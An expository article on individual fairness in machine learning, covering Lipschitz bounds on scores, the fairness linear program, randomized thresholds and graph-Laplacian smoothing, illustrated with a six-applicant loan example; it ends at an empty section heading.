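# Individual fairness as a Lipschitz bound, and how averaging over similar people approximates it

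## Scores, distances and the Lipschitz condition

Individual fairness requires automated decisions to treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. The idea comes from research on fairness in machine learning, where a typical case is a program that sorts loan applicants or job candidates. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave this requirement its usual mathematical form. They assumed a distance between people and required that the treatment of any two people differ by no more than that distance. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast one quantity can change as another changes. Many later methods drop the limit on every pair and instead move each person's score toward the scores of similar people. Working out how much of the original guarantee still holds requires exact definitions.

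Other fairness rules compare groups. The best known, statistical parity, requires a classifier to give the favourable outcome to the same share of each protected group, say men and women. Dwork and colleagues thought this insufficient, because a firm could satisfy it by interviewing its best male candidates and its weakest female ones, then cite the women's poor results to justify discriminating later. Individual fairness rules this out, because a well-qualified woman must have nearly the same chance as a man with similar qualifications. Two people are also enough to prove a violation, and *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that violations of any individual notion should be provable with finite evidence. Individual standards can conflict with group ones. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña,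 Kolic and colleagues, 2026) shows that when groups differ in their scores, adjusting those scores to equalise the groups means giving different results to people who differ only in group membership. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) attributes such conflicts to blunt use of the measures and holds that both standards express the same moral concerns.

### Scores and decisions

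A classifier takes the facts on record about a person and assigns a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of the favourable outcome, then compare it with a cut-off. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the usual reason for setting the cut-off at 1/2, which is that this rule makes the fewest mistakes when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A lender who loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer should set the cut-off higher.

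Cut-offs can treat similar people differently. With a cut-off of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 gets the loan and one who scores 0.49 does not, even though the classifier barely distinguishes between them. Dwork and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the decision. Their classifier assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes and draws the outcome from it. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, a single score describes the whole distribution, and an applicant with a score of 0.7 gets the loan with probability 0.7. An ordinary yes-or-no rule is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

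The word "score" has two meanings here. In the textbook account it is a forecast of whether the applicant will repay, while for Dwork and colleagues it is the applicant's chance of approval. The same algebra applies to both, but the protection differs, because a bound on forecasts does little to constrain decisions if the lender then applies a cut-off.

### Distance between people

The similarity metric d(x, x') measures how different two people are for the purposes of the task. Dwork and colleagues require only that the distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero from a person to themselves. A metric in the strict mathematical sense must also put different points a positive distance apart and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never more than the total distance through a third. The definition of fairness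 needs neither property, although some of the theorems in the 2011 paper assume the triangle inequality.

Two different people can be at distance zero once we drop the requirement that their distance be positive. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) mentions job applicants whose résumés differ only in the name. A metric that ignores names puts these applicants at distance zero, so the classifier must give them exactly the same chance.

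A metric constrains only how sharply treatment may change from one person to the next, so it does not determine who should get what. Dwork and colleagues imagine two advertisers using the same metric of creditworthiness, one seeking customers with good credit and the other seeking customers with poor credit. Both can comply with it. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric, but the definitions work with any metric.

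### The bound

Write M(x) for the distribution over outcomes that the classifier gives to person x, and D for some measure of the difference between two distributions. The condition of 2011 is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

The natural choice for D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the number of outcomes is finite, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. Suppose a bank shows each customer one of three credit card offers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one customer and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the total variation distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. The bank satisfies the Lipschitz condition only if the distance between these customers under the metric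 is at least 0.1.

With two outcomes the formula collapses. Let s(x) be the probability that x gets the favourable outcome, so that 1 − s(x) is the probability of the other one. Then

D(M(x), M(y)) = ½ ( |s(x) − s(y)| + |(1 − s(x)) − (1 − s(y))| ) = |s(x) − s(y)|,

because both terms in the bracket are equal. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) records the same identity. For yes-or-no decisions, then, the condition on distributions is just a condition on the difference between two scores.

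Later authors usually add a constant. In the form that Petersen and colleagues use, the Lipschitz bound reads

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

The 2011 version is the case L = 1. It differs from the general version only in scale, since doubling L has the same effect as doubling every distance, so a value of L is meaningful only if the units of d are known. If qualification runs from 0 to 1 and L is 2, two people whose qualifications differ by 0.1 can have scores that differ by at most 0.2. Once two people are 1/L or more apart, the bound no longer restricts their scores, because scores cannot differ by more than 1.

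Dwork and colleagues saw this dependence on scale as a weakness of total variation distance and offered an alternative based on the ratio between probabilities. The choice matters most for rare outcomes. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 differ by only 0.01, but the second applicant has twice the first's chance, and their distance under the ratio measure is log 2, or about 0.69. Most work on smoothing, including Zhao and Ng's *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), has kept the plain difference.

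A classifier that gives everybody the same score always satisfies the bound, because every difference in scores is zero, but it would be useless to a lender. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a linear program to find the classifier that minimizes the decision-maker's expected loss among those that satisfy the bound.

### Global and local constants

For a given classifier and a finite set of people, the global constant is the smallest L for which the bound holds for every pair. As Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) point out in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, this is the largest ratio of score difference to distance over all pairs of distinct people. Pairs at distance zero need separate treatment, since they place no constraint on L if their scores are equal, and no finite L satisfies the bound if their scores differ.

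The maximum ratio depends on a single pair, so it is an unstable measurement. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues therefore report the 99th percentile of the ratios. This is more stable, but 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, and almost 5,000 of those pairs can have ratios above the 99th percentile.

The local constant at radius r is the smallest L for which the bound holds for every pair no farther apart than r. It never decreases as r grows, since a larger radius includes more pairs, and it equals the global constant once r reaches the largest distance in the data. Mathematicians also use "locally Lipschitz" for a weaker property, that each point has some neighbourhood, however small, on which some constant works. Any scores on a finite set of people with positive distances between them have this property, because each neighbourhood can shrink until it contains one person. A local fairness requirement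 must therefore specify both a radius and a constant to restrict the scores.

### Six loan applicants

For example, six people apply for a loan, with qualifications of 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. The distance between two applicants is the difference in their qualifications. The lender approves everyone above 0.5 and refuses the rest, so the scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

Six people make fifteen pairs. Six of those pairs join applicants who got the same decision, and their ratio of score difference to distance is 0. Each of the other nine joins a refused applicant to an approved one, and since their scores differ by 1, the ratio is 1 divided by the distance:

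| Refused applicant | Approved at 0.55 | Approved at 0.80 | Approved at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.22 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 0.20 | 2.86 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 2.86 | 2.22 |

The middle pair, at 0.45 and 0.55, has ratio 10, so the global constant is 10. The local constant at radius 0.15 is also 10, because that pair lies within the radius. If the law required L = 2, five of the fifteen pairs would break the bound, including some whose members are not very alike. For example, the applicants at 0.10 and 0.55 are 0.45 apart, so their scores may differ by at most 0.9, but the cut-off produces a difference of 1.

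Moving the cut-off would not help. With L = 2, an approved applicant and a refused one must be at least 0.5 apart. But the largest gap between successive qualifications is 0.25, so any rule that approves some applicants and refuses others will treat two people less than 0.5 apart differently. Unless the lender approves or refuses all six, it can comply only by using scores strictly between 0 and 1.

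Smoothing is one way to get such scores. It replaces each score by a weighted average of the scores in the person's neighbourhood, or pulls the score toward that average. Take as the neighbourhood a ball of radius 0.15, meaning everyone within 0.15 of the applicant, including the applicant. Each ball then holds two people, and the six applicants fall into three separate couples. The averaging operator P is the table of weights that performs the calculation, with one row per applicant and each row summing to 1. In the row for the applicant at 0.45, P has a weight of ½ on that applicant, ½ on the applicant at 0.55 and 0 on everyone else. One round of averaging gives:

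| Qualification | Score from the cut-off | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The global constant falls from 10 to 2, so all fifteen pairs now satisfy the bound with L = 2. The steepest changes are between 0.20 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.80, where the score changes by 0.5 over a distance of 0.25. The local constant is 0 at radius 0.15, because the members of each couple have identical scores, but it is 2 at radius 0.25.

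The expected number of loans is still three, but the applicant at 0.55 now has an even chance of approval instead of a certain one, and the applicant at 0.45 has gained the probability that the other lost. The lender also has to carry out the draw. Suppose it instead applies another cut-off, at 0.5, and counts a score equal to the threshold as a yes, as Bian and You (2025) do in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*. It then approves four people, including the applicant at 0.45 but not the one at 0.20, and the global constant rises to 4. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition still holds after any further processing of a drawn outcome, but their result does not cover a cut-off applied to the score before any draw.

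Researchers disagree about which quantity a fair classifier must keep small, and the original cut-off gives different results under each definition. Dwork and colleagues apply the Lipschitz bound to every pair of applicants, and at L = 2 the cut-off violates it for five pairs. Petersen and colleagues apply the bound only to similar pairs. With the same L and a radius of 0.15, the cut-off violates it for one pair, the applicants at 0.45 and 0.55. Zhao and Ng measure unfairness by the residual, which is the gap between an applicant's score and the neighbourhood average. With the equal weights used above, the residual is 0.5 in size for each of the two middle applicants and 0 for the other four.

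## The case for bounding every pair of people

Applying the Lipschitz bound to every pair extends the guarantee to everyone. At L = 2, the lender's cut-off violates the bound for five pairs of loan applicants. Four of those pairs are more than 0.15 apart, so a check limited to closer pairs would miss them. For instance, the applicant at 0.20 has no near neighbour who did better, so the unfairness appears only in comparison with the applicant at 0.55. That applicant was certain to get the loan, although the bound allows a difference of at most 0.7 between the two applicants' chances.

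Dwork and colleagues wanted to rule out deliberate discrimination such as redlining, in which a bank refuses to serve whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or belong to a minority. Deleting race from the bank's data does not prevent this, since an address can indicate race. The global bound applies to how the bank treats people, whatever data it used. If the metric ignores addresses, a creditworthy resident of the refused neighbourhood can show a violation by pointing to any similar applicant elsewhere who had much better odds of approval.

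An auditor can prove a violation with a single pair of people whose scores differ by more than the bound allows, without examining the model or proving a motive. The metric can use information the classifier never had, an idea Dwork and colleagues credit to Boaz Barak. The auditor needs the scores, not just the decisions, because one approval and one refusal could come from any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Confirming compliance is much harder than refuting it, since every pair has to pass.

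The firm making decisions can pursue any goal within the bound. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds even if nobody knows or trusts the firm's aims, so they split the work between two parties. A trusted data owner holds the personal records and runs the classification. The firm only states how much it would lose from each possible outcome for each person. The fairness constraints do not depend on these stated losses, so the losses can reflect any commercial aim.

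### The fairness linear program

A linear program is an optimization problem in which the quantity to minimize and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. In the fairness program the unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each person. For a yes-or-no decision about n people, they reduce to n scores. Write aᵢ for the firm's loss if it approves person i and bᵢ for its loss if it refuses. The program is then

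minimize (1/n) Σᵢ [ sᵢ aᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) bᵢ ]

subject to |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair, and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 for every person.

Each absolute-value constraint is equivalent to two linear inequalities, one in each direction. Some permitted score always minimizes the expected loss, because a constant score satisfies the constraints under any metric and the set of permitted scores is closed and bounded.

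The program also works with more than two outcomes, and with either of the two measures of difference that Dwork and colleagues considered. Total variation distance becomes linear after the addition of some auxiliary unknowns. The log-ratio distance gives, for every outcome and every pair of people x and y, the constraint

(probability for x) ≤ e^d(x, y) · (probability for y).

For a given metric, bounding the log-ratio distance between two distributions is stricter than bounding their total variation distance, because the total variation distance is never larger. If one applicant has no chance of a loan, the log-ratio bound also leaves everyone at a finite distance from that applicant with no chance. When all distances are finite, a lender that wants to approve anybody must therefore give every applicant some chance. Differential privacy, a standard guarantee for people whose records are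 in a database, uses an inequality of the same form. Dwork and colleagues borrowed the exponential mechanism from that field, as an averaging method that needs less computation.

### The six applicants under a global bound

The lender in the loan example already likes the decisions its cut-off makes, so its loss can be the expected number of decisions that differ from those. With L = 2, the scores of the applicants at 0.45 and 0.55 may differ by only 0.2. The chance of approving the first and the chance of refusing the second must therefore add up to at least 0.8. Many solutions to the linear program reach this minimum, including scores of 0.3 and 0.5, scores of 0.5 and 0.7, and every pair in between with the same gap.

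Squaring the changes gives a single answer. Among the scores that satisfy the bound, the least-squares version finds those with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original scores. Geometrically, this projects the original scores onto the set of scores that satisfy the bound.

| Qualification | Cut-off | Projection, L = 2 | Projection, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
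| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

At L = 2, only the middle pair's scores have to change, and the squared penalty splits the change equally between them. One round of averaging over neighbours also satisfied the bound, but it set both middle scores to 0.5. Its sum of squared changes is 0.5, against 0.32 for the projection, so it moved the scores further than the bound required.

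At L = 1, every score changes. The applicants at 0.10 and 0.90 are only 0.8 apart, so if any applicant is certain to be approved, none can be certain to be refused. The lender wants low scores as low as possible and high scores as high as possible, so the gap between each applicant and the next is as large as the bound allows. The six scores can then only shift up or down together. The best shift from the qualifications is zero, because the qualifications and the original scores both average 0.5, so each applicant's score equals their qualification.

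Both answers lie on a ramp, which gives a person with qualification q a score of ½ + L(q − ½), clipped to the range 0 to 1. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained the same ramp for a decision-maker whose gain from choosing correctly grows in proportion to distance from the decision boundary, the point where both choices yield the same gain. Their ramp is optimal when people are distributed symmetrically around the boundary. More generally, they proved that the best policy under the bound randomizes only within a distance of 1/L from the boundary and treats everyone else as an unconstrained policy would.

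### Why the outcome has to be random

Scores such as 0.4 and 0.6 protect applicants only if the lender approves each applicant at random, with probability equal to their score. If it instead approves everyone whose projected score is above 0.5, it makes the original decisions again, and the global Lipschitz constant rises from 2 back to 10.

The guarantee still holds after a further rule is applied to the drawn outcome, as long as the rule depends only on that outcome. Any event after the rule, such as "the customer receives the loan", corresponds to some event before it, and total variation distance already limits how far two people's probabilities can differ for every event. If a branch office loses a tenth of all approvals at random, two applicants' probabilities of getting the loan fall from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.36 and 0.54, and the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18. If the branch rereads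 the applicant's file, it brings in new information and the guarantee no longer holds.

Dwork and colleagues apply this to online advertising, with the example of a tracking company that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments so that a bank could decide which credit card to show each visitor. If the company's randomized assignment of visitors to segments satisfies the bound, the bank's offers will too, however it matches cards to segments, provided that it sees only the segment.

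Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, randomize the threshold. Strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a better decision, such as students who take up activities to impress admissions officers. Under a fixed threshold, everyone who falls short by less than some margin changes their features to reach it. This lowers the effective cut-off by that margin, but two almost identical people on either side of it can still get opposite decisions, so no constant L holds for every pair. Their effort also differs sharply, because the person just inside the margin does everything needed to reach the threshold while the person just outside does nothing.

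A random threshold removes both jumps. Under the same threshold, two people receive different decisions only if it falls between their effective qualifications. If the threshold's probability density never exceeds L, the chance of this is at most L times the distance between those qualifications. In the loan example, with no gaming by applicants, a threshold drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75 has density 2 and gives exactly the projected scores for L = 2. The lender can draw one threshold for everybody or a new one for each applicant. With a shared threshold, the applicant at 0.45 never gets a loan when the one at 0.55 is refused, but with separate draws this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Both methods satisfy the bound because it restricts only each person's own chance of approval.

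Zuo and Khalili find the best threshold distribution with another linear program. They divide the possible thresholds into bins, 200 for one dataset and 80 for the other, and choose the density in each bin to minimize expected errors subject to the cap. The program has no constraints on pairs, but it requires a single measure of qualification that ranks everyone. They compared the results with the best fixed threshold using the F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses, and the loss in F1 differed greatly between the two datasets. On 5,000 borrowers simulated from credit score data, the strictest cap cut the largest ratio of score difference to distance from 4.421 to 0.100, while F1 fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On 18,692 law students' records, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, even the loosest cap lowered F1 from 0.680 to 0.587.

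### People outside the sample

The linear program scores only the people on its list, and a lender will meet new applicants. Copying the score of the nearest person on the list almost works. If every newcomer is within ε of someone listed, Dwork and colleagues showed, this adds at most 2ε to the permitted difference. A formula that the mathematician Edward McShane published in 1934 adds nothing. Given scores f(xᵢ) that satisfy the bound on the list, set

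f(x) = minᵢ [ f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ) ]

and replace any value above 1 by 1. Listed people keep their scores, because the bound already ensures that nobody else on the list gives them a smaller value. For two newcomers x and x', let xᵢ be the listed person who attains the minimum for x'. The triangle inequality puts d(x, xᵢ) at no more than d(x', xᵢ) + d(x, x'), so f(x) is at most f(x') + L · d(x, x'). Swapping the two newcomers gives the bound in the other direction.

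McShane's formula gives the highest score a newcomer can receive given the listed people's scores. The lowest is the maximum over i of f(xᵢ) − L · d(x, xᵢ), or 0 if that is negative. With the projected scores for L = 2, a newcomer at 0.50 must score exactly 0.5, while one at 0.30 can score anything from 0.1 to 0.2. If a lender gave the highest value to newcomers it likes and the lowest to the others, two newcomers close to each other might break the bound. Xue and colleagues avoid this by fixing the scores on the decision boundary first. They then take the highest permitted values on the side where approval is profitable and the lowest on the other side, and prove that the result satisfies the bound everywhere.

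### A guarantee for almost every pair

Many firms choose their scoring rule from a fixed family, such as weighted sums of features, which usually does not include a McShane extension. The chosen rule can then satisfy the bound for every pair in a sample and still violate it for other pairs. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) gives the example of a rule that discriminates against a small group that happens to be missing from the sample.

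Their remedy is to tolerate a few violations. They absorb L into the metric and call a scoring rule h approximately metric-fair, with tolerances α and γ, if two people x and x' drawn at random from the population satisfy

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x')| > d(x, x') + γ ] ≤ α.

At most a fraction α of pairs may exceed the bound by more than γ. "Probably" in the title refers to the small chance δ that the training sample is unrepresentative and the guarantee fails.

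This weaker property does carry over from a sample to the population. Rothblum and Yona proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the family that meets the tolerances α and γ on the sample also meets α + ε₁ and γ + ε₂ on the population. The required number of people grows in proportion to

r² · ln(1/δ) / (ε₁² ε₂²),

where r measures the richness of the family by how well its rules can fit random noise. Halving both ε₁ and ε₂ therefore takes sixteen times as many people. To measure fairness on the sample, they match its members into couples so that each person appears in only one pair. This makes the errors of different pairs independent, and it means that a sample of 1,000 people needs only 500 comparisons.

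The number of violations is still hard to optimize because it jumps as scores change. Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average excess over the bound. If that average is at most αγ, no more than a fraction α of pairs can have an excess above γ. This gives them efficient algorithms for linear rules and for logistic rules, which pass a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. For logistic rules, the running time grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve.

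Rothblum and Yona also proved that enforcing the bound for every pair can make learning intractable. In their construction, a trivial rule predicts everyone's label perfectly, and there are two possible metrics. The first puts all people at distance 1 from each other, which imposes no restriction. The second is identical except that each person has a hidden counterpart at distance zero with the opposite label, so any rule that satisfies the bound has an error rate of one half. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the metrics apart, so an efficient algorithm that never violates the bound must do little better than random guessing even under the first metric. McShane's formula doesn't solve this problem, because almost every newcomer is at distance 1 from everyone in the sample. If anyone in the sample scored 0, the formula would give almost all newcomers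 a score of 1. They concede that such metrics are contrived, and the proof rules out only methods that must work for every metric.

The relaxation loses much of the global bound's appeal. In a town of 10,000 people with α = 0.01, a rule could treat 50 residents unfairly compared with everyone else and still pass, because those 50 appear in just under 1% of pairs. The relaxation still protects larger groups on average, including groups that nobody named in advance. But a single mistreated person can no longer prove a violation by finding one comparable person who did better.

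### What the full guarantee costs

The most obvious drawback is the number of constraints. Bounding every pair among n people takes n(n − 1)/2 constraints, or about five billion for 100,000 applicants. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues object that programs built on the global bound become unwieldy and restrictive. Xue and colleagues accept the quadratic growth, but their method handles applicants one at a time and solves a new program only when the number of past applicants has doubled. It therefore solves at most 15 programs for 32,768 applicants.

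The bound also reduces the decision-maker's gains. In the model of Xue and colleagues, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/L² once L is large, so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter. This is because the bound changes decisions only for people within about 1/L of the decision boundary. Their share of the population is proportional to 1/L, and the loss for each of them is also at most proportional to 1/L. In tests on real records, raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased average accuracy from 74.31% to 76.76% for predicting income and from 54.01% to 57.47% for predicting employment. The tests used a convenient metric, which measured distances between people after statistically compressing their features into three numbers. The loss may differ under a metric that people would defend as fair.

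A more serious objection is that the work needed to find a suitable Lipschitz score can grow exponentially with the number of features. *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of finding the Lipschitz score whose worst deviation from a given baseline score is smallest. People are described by m features between 0 and 1, and the distance between two people is the largest difference in any one feature. In each round, an algorithm tries a complete scoring rule and receives the size of the worst deviation and a person for whom it occurs. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable error after T rounds is proportional to T^(−1/m), so an error of ε takes about (1/ε)^m rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 takes ten rounds with one feature, 1,000 with three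 and ten billion with ten.

The exponent comes from the number of separate places where the score can vary. If the feature space is divided into cells of width ε, there are (1/ε)^m of them. A Lipschitz score can vary by an amount proportional to ε in each cell, almost independently of the others, and each round reveals something about one person in one cell. The result is a worst case over all possible people. For a fixed list of people, the smallest possible worst deviation is half the largest excess over the bound. In the loan example at L = 2, the middle pair exceeds its limit by 0.8, so at least one score must move by at least 0.4, and the projection moves no score further than that.

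Xue and colleagues compared how the number of features affects learning for a lender with the fairness bound and one without it. The lender learns from experience and sees only the result of the decision it took. Without the bound, its total loss from inexperience over T applicants grows like √T. With the bound and d ≥ 4 features, the loss grows like T^((d−2)/(d−1)). They proved that no method does better in the worst case, at least when distance is the sum of the differences in the features. With the bound, halving the average loss per applicant takes 2^(d−1) times as many applicants, which is eight times as many with four features and 512 times with ten. Without it, halving the loss takes four times as many. The bound slows learning because the best ramp depends on how many people lie on each side of the boundary at every point along it. In their simulations with four features, the bounded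 lender's loss still grew at close to √T when the best score was constant along the boundary. It grew faster when they built a population for which that score varied.

All these results depend on the number of dimensions in the metric, which can be far smaller than the number of facts recorded about each person. If a regulator decides that only a credit score matters for a loan, m = 1 and the error in Bullins and colleagues' problem falls like 1/T. A metric based on many separate qualities makes finer distinctions between people, but the lender then needs far more data or computation to find the best score that satisfies the bound.

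## The case for comparing only similar people

Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, but most of the constraints in a global bound apply to pairs of dissimilar people. In the loan example with L = 1, the projection raised the weakest applicant's chance of approval from zero to one in ten because the strongest applicant was only 0.8 away. Petersen and colleagues argue in a 2021 NeurIPS paper that constraints on dissimilar people cause the global bound's sharp loss of accuracy, and that a method can drop them and still treat similar people similarly.

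Their example is a model that decides which of five job seekers will see an advertisement for a Python programming job. It picks Charlie and Dave but leaves out Alice, although all three have experience in Python. Showing Alice the advertisement fixes the unfairness. A global bound would also limit how differently the model treats these three and the other two job seekers, who are not similar to them.

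Comparing only similar people also requires less information. Under a global bound, someone must be able to defend the claim that two applicants are 0.45 apart and not 0.6. With the local comparison, we only need to know who is comparable with whom, and Petersen and colleagues accept yes-or-no judgements from a human annotator in place of a metric. But people without a better-treated near neighbour, such as the applicant at 0.20, no longer have grounds to complain.

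### From a metric to smoothed scores

The method adjusts the scores of an existing model and needs no access to the model itself. It starts by building a similarity graph, with a link between two people if their distance is at most a threshold τ. The weight of the link is

Wᵢⱼ = exp(−θ · d(xᵢ, xⱼ)²) if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The weight is 1 at distance zero and falls along a Gaussian curve as distance grows, with θ controlling how quickly. If the information comes from an annotator, every link has weight 1.

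Write ŷᵢ for the original score of person i. The new scores s minimize

Σᵢ (sᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ Wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where the second sum counts each link once. The first sum keeps the new scores near the original ones. The second is the Laplacian penalty, which is large when closely linked people have very different scores. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

The name comes from the graph Laplacian Δ, a matrix with each person's total link weight on the diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ everywhere else. In this notation the penalty is sᵀΔs. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives s − ŷ + λΔs = 0, so the solution is

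s = (I + λΔ)⁻¹ ŷ.

The matrix (I + λΔ)⁻¹ has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1, so every new score is a weighted average of the original scores and stays between 0 and 1. The columns also sum to 1, so smoothing leaves the average score unchanged.

Inverting a matrix takes time proportional to n³ for n people, which is too slow for large datasets. Petersen and colleagues therefore also give a method that updates a few scores at a time. Holding everyone else's score fixed and solving for person i gives

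sᵢ ← (ŷᵢ + λ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ) / (1 + λ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ),

with both sums running over the person's neighbours. This is a weighted average, with weight 1 on the person's own original score and weight λWᵢⱼ on each neighbour's current score. Someone without neighbours keeps the original score, and someone with many neighbours feels a stronger pull. In their experiments, ten passes through the data were enough.

### The six applicants with a penalty

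If every pair of loan applicants within 0.15 of each other has a link of weight 1, the graph has three links, one for each couple. The lowest two applicants both have a score of 0 and the highest two both have a score of 1, so the penalty on those two links is already zero, and these four scores stay the same for any λ.

Only the middle pair's scores change. They start at 0 and 1, and the solution leaves them 1/(1 + 2λ) apart, centred on 0.5. With λ = 2, the gap is 0.2 and the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, the same as in the projection for L = 2. The update rule reaches the same answer by giving weight ⅓ to an applicant's original score and ⅔ to the neighbour's current one. The score of the applicant at 0.45 goes from 0 to 0.67, then to 0.52 and 0.45 on the next two passes, and settles at 0.4.

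With λ = 4.5, the middle scores are 0.45 and 0.55, and the local constant at radius 0.15 is 1. This requires changing only two scores, whereas achieving L = 1 for every pair required changing all six, and the sum of squared changes falls from 0.505 to 0.405. The other twelve pairs, all more than 0.15 apart, still exceed the bound with L = 1. On the local view this doesn't matter, because those pairs aren't similar. Whether limits on near pairs can also constrain distant ones is a separate mathematical question.

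The match between λ = 2 and L = 2 is a coincidence of this small graph. Suppose nine refused applicants scored 0.45 and one approved applicant scored 0.55, all linked to each other. With λ = 2, the gap between their chances of approval would shrink to 1/21, or about 0.05, and the approved applicant's chance would fall from 100% to 14%. The projection for L = 2 would leave that applicant with a 28% chance, which the penalty matches only if λ is 0.4. A given λ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed Lipschitz constant, because its effect depends on how many neighbours people have.

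The penalty also gives two people at distance zero less protection than the Lipschitz bound does. The bound requires them to have identical scores, but the penalty gives their link a weight of 1, like that of any other very close pair. If their original scores differ and neither has other neighbours, some gap between their scores remains for every finite λ.

New applicants get a single update, with everyone else's score held fixed. This is fast, but it can break a bound that the earlier scores satisfied. Suppose λ = 2 and the lender's cut-off refuses a newcomer at 0.50. The newcomer's two neighbours have smoothed scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so the update gives (0 + 2 × 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.4. The applicant at 0.55 scores 0.2 more and is only 0.05 away, a ratio of 4. McShane's formula would have given the newcomer 0.5 and kept the ratio at 2.

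For classifiers that output probabilities, Petersen and colleagues also measure differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. They proved that using this divergence amounts to applying the same formula to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two outcomes' probabilities. Suppose two linked people have scores of 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = 2, smoothing the probabilities gives 0.42 and 0.58, while smoothing the log-odds gives 0.39 and 0.61.

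### What the penalty measures in a large sample

Petersen and colleagues connect a sum of squared differences over links to a Lipschitz constant by letting the sample grow while the links get shorter. If two people are a small distance h apart along a single scale, their scores differ by about h times the slope of the score. The squared difference is about h² times the squared slope, and dividing by the typical squared length of a link leaves the squared slope.

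Their theorem makes this precise. They drop the threshold and use Gaussian weights with θ = 1/(2σ²), scaled so that the weights around each point integrate to 1. The bandwidth σ is the distance over which a link fades. As the number of people n goes to infinity and σ goes to zero,

(2 / n²σ²) · sᵀΔs → E[ ‖∇s(x)‖² · p(x) ],

where E is the average over the population, p(x) is the density of people around x, and ‖∇s(x)‖ is the steepest slope of the score at x per unit of distance under the metric.

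The theorem assumes a Mahalanobis distance, which is like straight-line distance but can give different weights to different features. People's features must lie in a closed and bounded region, and their density must be smooth and stay between two positive limits. The score must have bounded first and second derivatives, with a slope of zero at the edge of the region. This excludes the lender's cut-off, which has a jump and makes the rescaled penalty grow without limit. The theorem also assumes that the scoring rule is chosen in advance, whereas the smoothed scores depend on the sample.

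The bandwidth σ must not shrink too fast, or people will have no near neighbours. Petersen and colleagues require nσ² to go to infinity. With more than four features, this condition is not enough, because the number of pairs within one bandwidth of each other is proportional to n²σᵐ for m features, which can go to zero even while nσ² grows. The result holds if n²σᵐ also goes to infinity.

The paper concludes that the penalty enforces a local form of individual fairness, defined as a limit on the average steepness of the score. For practical purposes, it restates this as a Lipschitz bound on all pairs of people within some small distance. The theorem supports only the limit on the average, because the mean squared slope can be small even when the score is steep for a few people.

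The limit contains the density p(x), so crowded regions count for more. If two regions are equally large and the score is equally steep in both, but one has nine times as many people, that region contributes 81 times as much to the penalty. One factor of nine comes from its number of people and the other from its density. The penalty therefore gives people with unusual records little protection.

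The normalized Laplacian, I − P, removes this effect. The averaging operator P is built by dividing each link weight by the square roots of both people's total link weights, then rescaling each row to sum to 1. The penalty now tends to E[‖∇s(x)‖²], so every person counts equally and the crowded region contributes only nine times as much. The theorem requires much more data in this case, because nσ^(m+4)/log(1/σ) must go to infinity. With ten features, halving the bandwidth while keeping that quantity constant requires more than 16,000 times as many people.

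### Tests on words, biographies and comments

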